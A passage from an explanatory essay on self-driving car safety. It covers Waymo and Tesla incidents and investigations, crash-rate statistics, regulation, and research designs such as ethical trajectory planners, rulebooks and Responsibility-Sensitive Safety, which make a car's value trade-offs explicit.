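so 2ad = 17² − 6² = 253, in miles per hour squared. From 15 miles per hour, the car needs only 15² = 225 to stop completely. It would therefore have stopped just short of her if it had started braking at the same place, equally hard. Changing where the braking began would change the answer, and so might the girl's own movement, but a difference of two miles per hour could plausibly have prevented the collision.

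Here the software seems to have detected the child as soon as it could. Waymo hasn't disclosed how the software chose its speed beforehand, among children and parked cars, or whether that speed came from a neural network, a rule or the map of speed limits. NHTSA is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" and how it was meant to behave near schools. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have published a conclusion by mid-November 2026.

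### Tesla at red lights

Customers who use Tesla's Full Self-Driving are supposed to catch its mistakes. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering about 2.88 million vehicles, into traffic violations that occurred with the software engaged. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 people injured and nobody killed. The most common incidents were driving through red lights and moving into lanes with oncoming traffic.

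In at least some of the red-light cases, the car had come to a full stop before it drove into the junction. It may have misread the light or learned to set off on some other cue, such as traffic moving in the next lane. The research planner GTRS had learned a similar link between traffic lights and the car ahead, but there is no evidence that Tesla's network has. Some owners complained that the display showed the wrong light, which suggests a perception fault, though an end-to-end system's driving does not necessarily depend on what it displays.

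Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understands that Tesla has dealt with the problem there, but the agency doesn't describe the remedy. A change that applied only to that junction would protect people there without removing the cause elsewhere.

NHTSA is mainly asking whether drivers had any warning, or enough time to intervene. In some cases the car moved into an opposing lane with little warning. A driver's legal duty to supervise does not protect people in the oncoming lane if the car swerves faster than the driver can react. In December 2025 the agency sent Tesla a formal request for information (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025), and it doesn't appear to have announced an outcome since.

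A separate inquiry, into whether the software detects when glare or dust has blinded its cameras, became an engineering analysis of 3.2 million vehicles in March 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports this and a crash in Fairfield, California, that October, in which a Tesla drove through a closed stretch of freeway and seriously injured two police officers. The driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators haven't confirmed that the system was on. Also that month, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner's evidence is three links to videos, and the agency hasn't yet decided whether to investigate.

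### Safer on average

These incidents don't show that automated cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and the better evidence suggests that Waymo's are safer. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused suspected serious injuries or worse. The researchers work for Waymo, but the crash reports they used are public, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

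Tesla's comparison is much less useful. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that the company counts 6.0 million miles per major collision with Full Self-Driving engaged, against 0.66 million for the average American driver, and advertises the software as nine times safer than a human. When people drive Teslas themselves with the active safety features on, the company's figure is 2.0 million miles, which cuts the advantage to three times. Nobody has audited these numbers. The Full Self-Driving figure also includes the effect of an attentive driver, who may have prevented many collisions, so it can't show how safe the software would be alone.

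A fleet's average crash rate R combines its rates in all kinds of situation:

R = Σₛ wₛ · rₛ

Here wₛ is the share of miles driven in situation s and rₛ is the crash rate in it. Suppose that human drivers cause four injury crashes per million miles everywhere, and that an automated fleet causes 0.8. In one situation, which makes up one mile in 10,000, the fleet is ten times as dangerous as people and causes 40. Its average is then

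0.9999 × 0.8 + 0.0001 × 40 ≈ 0.804

and it still has 79.9 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Even after 270 million miles, the fleet would have had only about one injury crash in that situation. These figures are invented, but any statistic that averages over all driving has the same limitation.

Crash rates also omit dangerous behaviour that happens not to hurt anyone. No school-bus incident in Waymo's recall filing involved a collision, so none of them counts toward the company's crash rate. Waymo could therefore announce the recall and, in the same statement, claim twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers without contradicting itself (Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025)).

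The same thing happened on California's freeways. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 because they failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In November, three of its cars drove into the same closed construction site on Route 101, and another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt on Route 101, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo suspended freeway trips elsewhere too (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars share their software, so others could make the same mistake at similar sites, which is a good reason for a regulator to act before anybody is injured.

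Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *Nature Communications*, matched accidents of automated and human-driven vehicles by circumstances. The automated vehicles were less likely to have an accident in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning. Much of the data came from early test fleets, and the study lacked mileage data for each condition, so its ratios may not hold for today's robotaxis.

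The number of crashes can also rise while the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the crash rate per million miles fell. The city probably became safer if those miles replaced human driving, but if they were extra trips, some people were hit who otherwise wouldn't have been.

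### What the law requires developers to record and prove

Regulators can ask a developer for recorded data, a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) or an explanation of a specific decision. Current rules mainly require data. Several also require something like a safety case, but none makes approval depend on explaining why a car chose one manoeuvre over another.

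In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, not driving decisions. Tesla certified the Cybercab, a robotaxi without pedals or a steering wheel, and NHTSA began auditing the technical basis for that certification only on the day the cars entered service (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes, the serious ones within five days. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision the day it happened and filed the required report five days later. But companies can have parts of their reports withheld as confidential, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from the redacted versions.

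NHTSA can demand more information once it opens an investigation, and it can press for a recall. States can restrict permits, as California did, and make a company prove that it has fixed a fault before its cars return to the road. Regulators mostly use these powers after something has gone wrong.

The European Union requires fully automated vehicles to be approved before use. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer has to document its safety concept, have its safety management audited, record data and report serious occurrences once the vehicles are in use, which is in substance a safety case. The regulation also forbids weighing people by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable, and giving people inside the vehicle priority over those outside it. As with the German ban, an inspector would struggle to check whether an end-to-end network follows these rules.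 The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but that right doesn't cover a car's driving.

UN Regulation 157, which many countries apply to level 3 systems, requires a data recorder that logs when the system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can use this log to establish whether the driver or the system was driving, but not why a car swerved. In January 2026, a UN working party backed a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which relies mainly on a safety case.

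Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. The act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. It also makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold safety information, so a report like Cruise's could lead to prosecution. The act leaves many detailed requirements to later regulations, and the government plans to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

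A lawsuit may help an injured person find out why a crash happened. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that a defect was likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer that can't explain why its car hit someone would then have to prove that the car wasn't defective.

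## Adding explicit ethical rules to learned driving

A manufacturer could explain a collision more easily if its car weighed risks by a formula that a court could read. Several research groups have designed formulas or rules of this kind for cars that learn from data to see, and sometimes to drive. These designs make at least some of the car's values explicit, but they usually depend on a learned network to detect the people those values protect.

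### The case for a hybrid system

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) make the most general proposal in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*. They contrast neural networks with symbolic AI, which reasons with facts and rules written by people. They argue that neural networks adapt poorly, make decisions that are hard to explain and reproduce the biases in their data, so people can't correct the values behind a decision. Symbolic systems are easier to inspect but bad at recognising images, and experts have to write and maintain every rule.

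In one proposed hybrid system, neural networks process the sensor data, identify objects and predict movements. A symbolic layer then plans the car's path using an ethical goal function, which scores possible outcomes by the harm they involve. Developers would be responsible for the car's technical competence, while regulators would oversee the goal function.

Much of this resembles an ordinary modular driving system, with the goal function as its cost function. Gros and colleagues add a new method for deciding what the cost function should contain, based on a framework called augmented utilitarianism. A utilitarian formula counts only outcomes, but the augmented version also includes who acts, what they do and how the people affected experience it. An injury to someone on the pavement after the car swerves could therefore count as worse than the same injury to someone in the road.

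The initial list of attributes includes physical damage, psychological damage, moral responsibility, legality and damage to the vehicle. Members of the public would rank these in high-risk and low-risk scenarios, explain their rankings and suggest missing attributes. Regulators would check the result against the law, and the process would repeat as values change.

Asking for reasons is an improvement on the Moral Machine, where, as Gros and colleagues point out, a participant may save a child because the child is vulnerable or because of the years the child has left to live. Vulnerability is a good reason to give children more room on an ordinary street. But counting the years left would mean weighing people by age, which German law forbids in an unavoidable accident.

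But a ranking doesn't include weights. Even if everybody ranks physical damage above legality, that doesn't determine whether a planner should cross a solid line to lower a cyclist's risk of injury by one in a million. Gros and colleagues didn't build a planner, so they never had to choose those weights.

### GAIA-1 makes videos of driving

Their main example of a purely learned driving system is "Wayve's Gaia", which they describe as learning to drive directly from camera images. This confuses Wayve's driving software with its GAIA model, which generates videos of driving. *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model converts each video frame into 576 tokens. A network with 6.5 billion weights then predicts the next frame's tokens from earlier frames, text, the car's speed and the curvature of its path. A second network turns the tokens back into video.

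A user of GAIA-1 can specify the car's speed and curvature and see what its camera might then record, whereas a driving system has to produce the speed and curvature itself. The model also ran too slowly for real-time use when Wayve published the paper.

In *Wayve Releases GAIA-1 Technical Report to Advance World Models for Autonomy*, Wayve (2023) recommended GAIA-1's videos for research, training and validation. Later versions have similar uses. In *GAIA-2*, Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025) present the model as a way to simulate driving scenes from several camera views, and the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International describes it as an offboard tool for developing Wayve's driving software. EVMagz reports that GAIA-3 is for evaluating driving systems.

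Developers can make a video model part of a driving system by adding a component that chooses actions. The French computing agency GENCI describes a project in which one network, VaViM, predicts video frames and another, VaVAM, uses what VaViM has learned to generate trajectories.

The mistake about GAIA-1 barely weakens the argument about opacity, because Wayve says its driving software is also learned end to end. It matters more for the claim that deep learning lacks an explicit model of the world. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) classes GAIA-1 as an explicit world model because it generates future scenes step by step. Gros and colleagues use "explicit" for a model that defines objects and the relations between them. GAIA-1 isn't explicit in that sense, so an inspector could watch it predict that a woman will step off the kerb but couldn't look up why. It is also unclear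 how much such predictions help a car to drive. *World Models* (2026) treats as an open question whether realistic video improves planning or merely provides extra training data.

### Can a learned system adapt?

Gros and colleagues argue that deep networks can't properly update their picture of the world when they encounter something new, because they lack causal understanding. GAIA-1 is some evidence against this. Hu and colleagues made it generate videos of a car veering out of its lane, which the expert drivers in its training data would not have done. The geometry of the scene remained accurate, and in one video an oncoming vehicle manoeuvred to avoid the car. These examples were hand-picked, but a model that could only repeat its training recordings wouldn't have produced them.

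Newer results contradict the strong form of the claim. The planner trained only in Boston had fewer collisions in one district of Singapore once it could adapt as it ran, and Apple's Gigaflow driver learned to drive well without any human examples. The weaker claim that networks adapt unreliably is still well supported. Even after adapting, the Boston planner had a far higher collision rate in that district than in Boston.

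Gros and colleagues cite unexpected road closures as something a learned system may handle badly, and in November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction site. But Waymo's system already combines learned driving with explicit checks, so adding such checks does not guarantee that a car will avoid these errors.

The theoretical argument, if it is right, also counts against symbolic AI. Gros and colleagues cite research by Roli and colleagues, who argue that no algorithm can fully deal with new possibilities because nobody can list in advance everything an object might be used for. A hand-written knowledge base depends even more directly on what its writers thought to list than a learned system does.

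### A planner that distributes risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022 preprint; journal version 2023) presents a planner with an explicit ethical cost function. The planner generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk each one poses to every detected road user. It sets aside trajectories that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, as long as a better one exists, then carries out the one with the lowest cost and plans again.

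The risk to person i from trajectory u is the highest value over the planning period of

pᵢ(u) · Hᵢ(u)

Here pᵢ is the probability of a collision, which depends on a neural network's forecast of where that person will go. Hᵢ is the estimated harm, from 0 to 1. For person A in a collision with B, harm depends mainly on how abruptly A's speed changes:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

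H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

Here m and v are mass and speed, and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The researchers estimated the constants c from American crash data, separately for people in vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. They left out age, gender and property damage.

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist riding in the same direction at 20 km/h. She and her bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms. The collision changes her speed by 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h, so she suffers nearly all the harm.

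Geisslinger and colleagues combine the following five principles.

| Principle | How the planner applies it |
|---|---|
| Lowest overall risk | J_B is the average risk of all detected road users |
| Equality | J_E is the average difference in risk between any two of them |
| Protecting the worst-off | J_M is the greatest possible harm to anyone, raised to a power γ of at least 1 |
| Responsibility | J_R adds up the shares of risk for which people are themselves responsible |
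| Maximum acceptable risk | A trajectory above the limit is allowed only if there is no better option |

Four of them make up the risk cost:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

(The preprint has J_B in the last term, but its text makes clear that this should be J_R.) The planner adds costs for comfort and progress only when a trajectory meets all the requirements. Otherwise it considers only risk.

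In this formula, the two engineers' dispute about the car between a lorry and a cyclist is about the relative size of two weights, w_B and w_E. With the risks from that example, the average risk is lowest when the cyclist gets 1.5 metres, and the differences in risk are smallest when she gets 1.8. If comfort, progress and responsibility are left out, the planner chooses 1.8 metres unless w_B is more than about 3.2 times w_E. The term for the worst-off does not affect the choice, because it ignores probability and the worst possible injury is the same in every position.

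People can find and correct faults in the formula by reading it, which they could not do with the weights of an end-to-end network. For example, the researchers gave all principles equal weight in their tests, and with those weights the planner can choose a trajectory that puts the lorry driver at greater risk and helps nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down. It happens because the lorry driver is the person at least risk, so each extra point of risk to him adds a third of a point to J_B but takes two-thirds of a point off J_E. Setting w_E below half of w_B prevents this, and the planner can still give the cyclist her 1.8 metres.

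Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish version that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner put pedestrians and cyclists at significantly lower risk than the selfish one, while the risk to the car was about the same. Other road users suffered similar harm in simulated collisions with both planners, though there were few collisions to compare.

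The researchers left the responsibility principle, the most questionable of the five, out of the test because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. Under this principle, the planner discounts part of a person's risk if that person causes the danger by breaking a traffic rule, partly so that pedestrians don't step out just because they know the car will stop. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the software can't distinguish someone who is careless from someone running for their life. It also has no information about age, so it could discount the risk to a child who runs into the road, although children are least able to judge traffic.

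### Rules in order of priority

A rulebook ranks values, so no gain in comfort can make up for a collision, as a large enough gain could if the values were weighted. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the method at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

Each rule is a function that measures how badly a trajectory breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds above the limit, and a rule against harming people might measure the energy transferred to human bodies. Such a harm rule gives the car a reason to slow down even when a collision is unavoidable, which the PDM score doesn't. The rules are ranked, and trajectory x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, y breaks a higher-ranked rule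 more badly than x.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a stationary vehicle that partly blocks the lane. The car has four options.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the vehicle | Crosses the lane line | Passes or stops too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop behind it | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes | Short |
| c: move out | No | Yes | No | Longer |
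| d: move out further | No | Yes | No | Longest |

In this example, avoiding the blockage ranks highest and path length lowest. Trajectory a comes last because it does not avoid the blockage. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the car chooses b, because c and d both cross the line. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the car rules out b and chooses c, which is shorter than d. An inspector can read the ranking and predict the manoeuvre. If the stationary vehicle were a cyclist, the ranking of the same two rules would determine whether the car gave her the extra metre of clearance.

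If a strict ranking always put more clearance before progress, the car would move as far away from everyone as it could, or never overtake at all. Censi and colleagues avoid this with a threshold, C₀, beyond which extra clearance no longer counts, so C₀ sets the trade-off between the cyclist's safety and the passengers' time. They suggest learning C₀ from data so that the car fits in with local driving habits, but if local drivers pass cyclists too closely, the car will learn to do the same.

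Another of their experiments shows how much the ranking of collisions can matter. They made the planner respond as if two vehicles had appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. With all collisions ranked equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When they ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. The second ranking led to a faster collision, but one that was not the car's fault. Some people would defend that choice and others would find it shocking, but because the ranking is explicit, they can see which rule they disagree about.

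### A layer that can veto a trajectory

Developers can also let a network plan freely and add a separate program that rejects dangerous trajectories, but this requires a precise definition of "dangerous". *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) offers one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS consists of mathematical versions of five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and being careful where visibility is limited. RSS doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it can be applied to a learned one.

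For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to b_max, and that the rear car takes time ρ to respond, accelerates at up to a in the meantime, and then brakes at b_min or harder.

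Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. These values are illustrative.

d = 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1 = 22.8 metres

If the network plans to follow 15 metres behind another car and the safe gap is longer, the rule layer rejects the plan and makes the car brake until the gap is safe again. An engineer investigating a crash can repeat the safe-gap calculation by hand, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

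| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Values above | 22.8 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 18.8 m |
| Rear car always brakes at 7 m/s² or more | 11.0 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 34.9 m |

The required following distance halves if the rear car is assumed to brake harder, but that car may then have to brake sharply in front of whoever is behind it. That choice shifts risk to another person, even though it looks like a technical setting. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values, since very cautious ones would prevent normal traffic flow.

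If the front car stays within its assumed limits and doesn't reverse, a rear car that follows the rule can't run into it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of this for movement along the lane and uses the proof to derive monitors that can test driving code in simulation. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, considers such proofs the main attraction of the approach, but discusses how far it still is from proving a whole driving system safe.

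Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) guarantees only that a car won't be at fault in an accident, so a car that follows every rule can still be hit by somebody else. RSS also gives little help with moral dilemmas. Its fifth rule requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. If every escape route endangers someone else, that rule doesn't determine whom to protect.

### Limiting which choices the car may make

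A more recent proposal lets the car decide some value trade-offs but requires it to refer others to a person or another system. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) start from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle may drive. They add a list of goals that the car may trade against one another, conditions for entering and leaving the domain, and a specification of who or what takes over when the car leaves it.

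One example is a car on a motorway that may balance emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow. The driver has agreed to a journey up to 20 per cent longer. If the car's confidence that it will exceed this limit reaches 85 per cent, it must ask the driver. If its confidence that it will have to leave the motorway within 30 seconds reaches 70 per cent, it must hand over control. An inspector could read these limits and check the car's records against them.

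The method could also help if cyclists complain that a car intimidates them by overtaking too closely, even though it obeys the law. Rakow and colleagues suggest that developers record details such as lighting and splashing water until they understand the complaint. They could then improve the car's ability to recognise discomfort, forbid close passes, or give travel time less weight. This process lets people outside the car point out a value that the designers forgot, which an inspection of the finished formula does not.

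Rakow and colleagues haven't implemented or tested the idea, and they leave open how to decide whether a car has failed morally. Handing over to a driver takes time, so it suits a choice between emissions and punctuality better than one about the woman at the kerb, which the car has to make within seconds. A driverless car has no driver to ask, and a remote assistant can be wrong, as Waymo's was about the school bus in Austin.

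### When perception gets a person wrong

Explicit rules apply to objects as the perception software identifies them. The table shows what can go wrong in each design if that software misses a cyclist or mistakes her for a car.

| Design | Cyclist overlooked | Cyclist mistaken for a car |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical planner | Her risk is missing from the cost | The planner underestimates her injuries |
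| Rulebook | Passing close to her breaks no rule | Rules specific to cyclists don't apply |
| Safety layer | It can't check the distance to her unless it has another source of information | It may use the wrong assumptions about her movements |
| Value-aligned domain | The car doesn't notice the conflict, so it doesn't hand over | The car doesn't consider her comfort as a cyclist |

The ethical planner's error can be large. If it classifies the 90-kilogram cyclist in the example as another 1,500-kilogram car, it calculates that her speed will change by 15 km/h instead of 28, and it uses the harm estimate for someone protected by a vehicle. Misclassification has happened on real roads, as when Uber's software in Tempe changed its label for Elaine Herzberg several times.

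Geisslinger and colleagues calculate collision probabilities only from uncertainty about where people will go, not about whether the system has detected and classified them correctly. Developers could extend the method by weighting each possible pedestrian by the detector's confidence. This would help with uncertain detections but not with people the detector missed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead require at least two independent subsystems to detect every object, which protects people only to the extent that the subsystems don't miss the same ones.

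The designs do make such failures easier to investigate. If the record of detected objects doesn't include the cyclist, engineers can rule out the ethical formula and start with perception. But a formula that treats everyone equally can't correct for a detector that finds adults more reliably than children.

### Who writes the rules, and who sets the weights

Writing and ranking the rules takes a lot of work. Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production software, built for driving in a limited area, used about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Ranking 200 rules individually would mean comparing up to 19,900 pairs. If the rules were sorted into a dozen groups, as they propose, there would be 66 pairs of groups to compare, and the rules within each group would still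 need to be ordered.

Even with a complete ranking of rules, a car will encounter situations that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. The ranking may then produce an answer that nobody would have chosen. Cruise's software pulled over with a woman under the car because its rule for minor collisions had no exception for that. Rules written in advance can be as brittle as learned behaviour, although engineers can usually find and change a faulty rule faster.

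The designs also leave the most contested choices to others. Geisslinger and colleagues don't recommend particular weights or a maximum acceptable risk. They want a social consensus but also consider letting countries, cultures or even individual users set different values. Individual choice seems reasonable for comfort but much less so for the risk to other people, such as cyclists, who have no say in the car's settings. In surveys, participants preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers at all costs.

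Censi and colleagues argue that priorities affecting safety and liability should be set in national or global regulations after public debate, not by engineers. RSS raises the same issue. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes it as permitting assertive but not aggressive driving, a distinction that depends on what a particular society accepts. Learned preferences could inform such decisions, but people would still have to decide which preferences should count.

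### The reply from end-to-end developers

Developers of end-to-end systems answer that no set of written rules can cover every situation in real traffic. Their best example of a trade-off that changes with every scene is Elluswamy's puddle. A network can learn thousands of such trade-offs without anyone writing them down. Wayve claimed in 2023 that its system "can quickly and safely adapt to new driving domains anywhere in the world", but the company was describing its own product, so the claim is not evidence.

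Some evidence supports the reply. Hu and colleagues predicted GAIA-1's final error on roads it had not seen from the errors of much smaller models, and concluded that more data and computing power would improve it further. However, this result concerns predicting video, not driving. Gigaflow's benchmark results are more relevant but didn't test perception, and other planners did worse in cities missing from their training data. None of these studies compares an end-to-end car with a rule-based or hybrid one on the same public roads. Waymo, which has the best-documented safety record, uses a hybrid system.

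Better generalisation would also answer only part of the objection. It makes a car more competent in unfamiliar places, but the car may still repeat the bad habits of the drivers it learned from, along with the good ones. A network trained on drivers who pass cyclists too closely could do the same in every new city.

Instead of encoding 200 rules, developers could let a network plan the trajectory and enforce only a few limits that are easy to state and measure, such as a following distance and a minimum gap when overtaking a cyclist. A minimum gap of 1.5 metres would rule out the close pass that received a PDM score of 100. The network would still set the gap above that minimum, such as whether to leave the cyclist 1.5 or 1.8 metres when a lorry is alongside.
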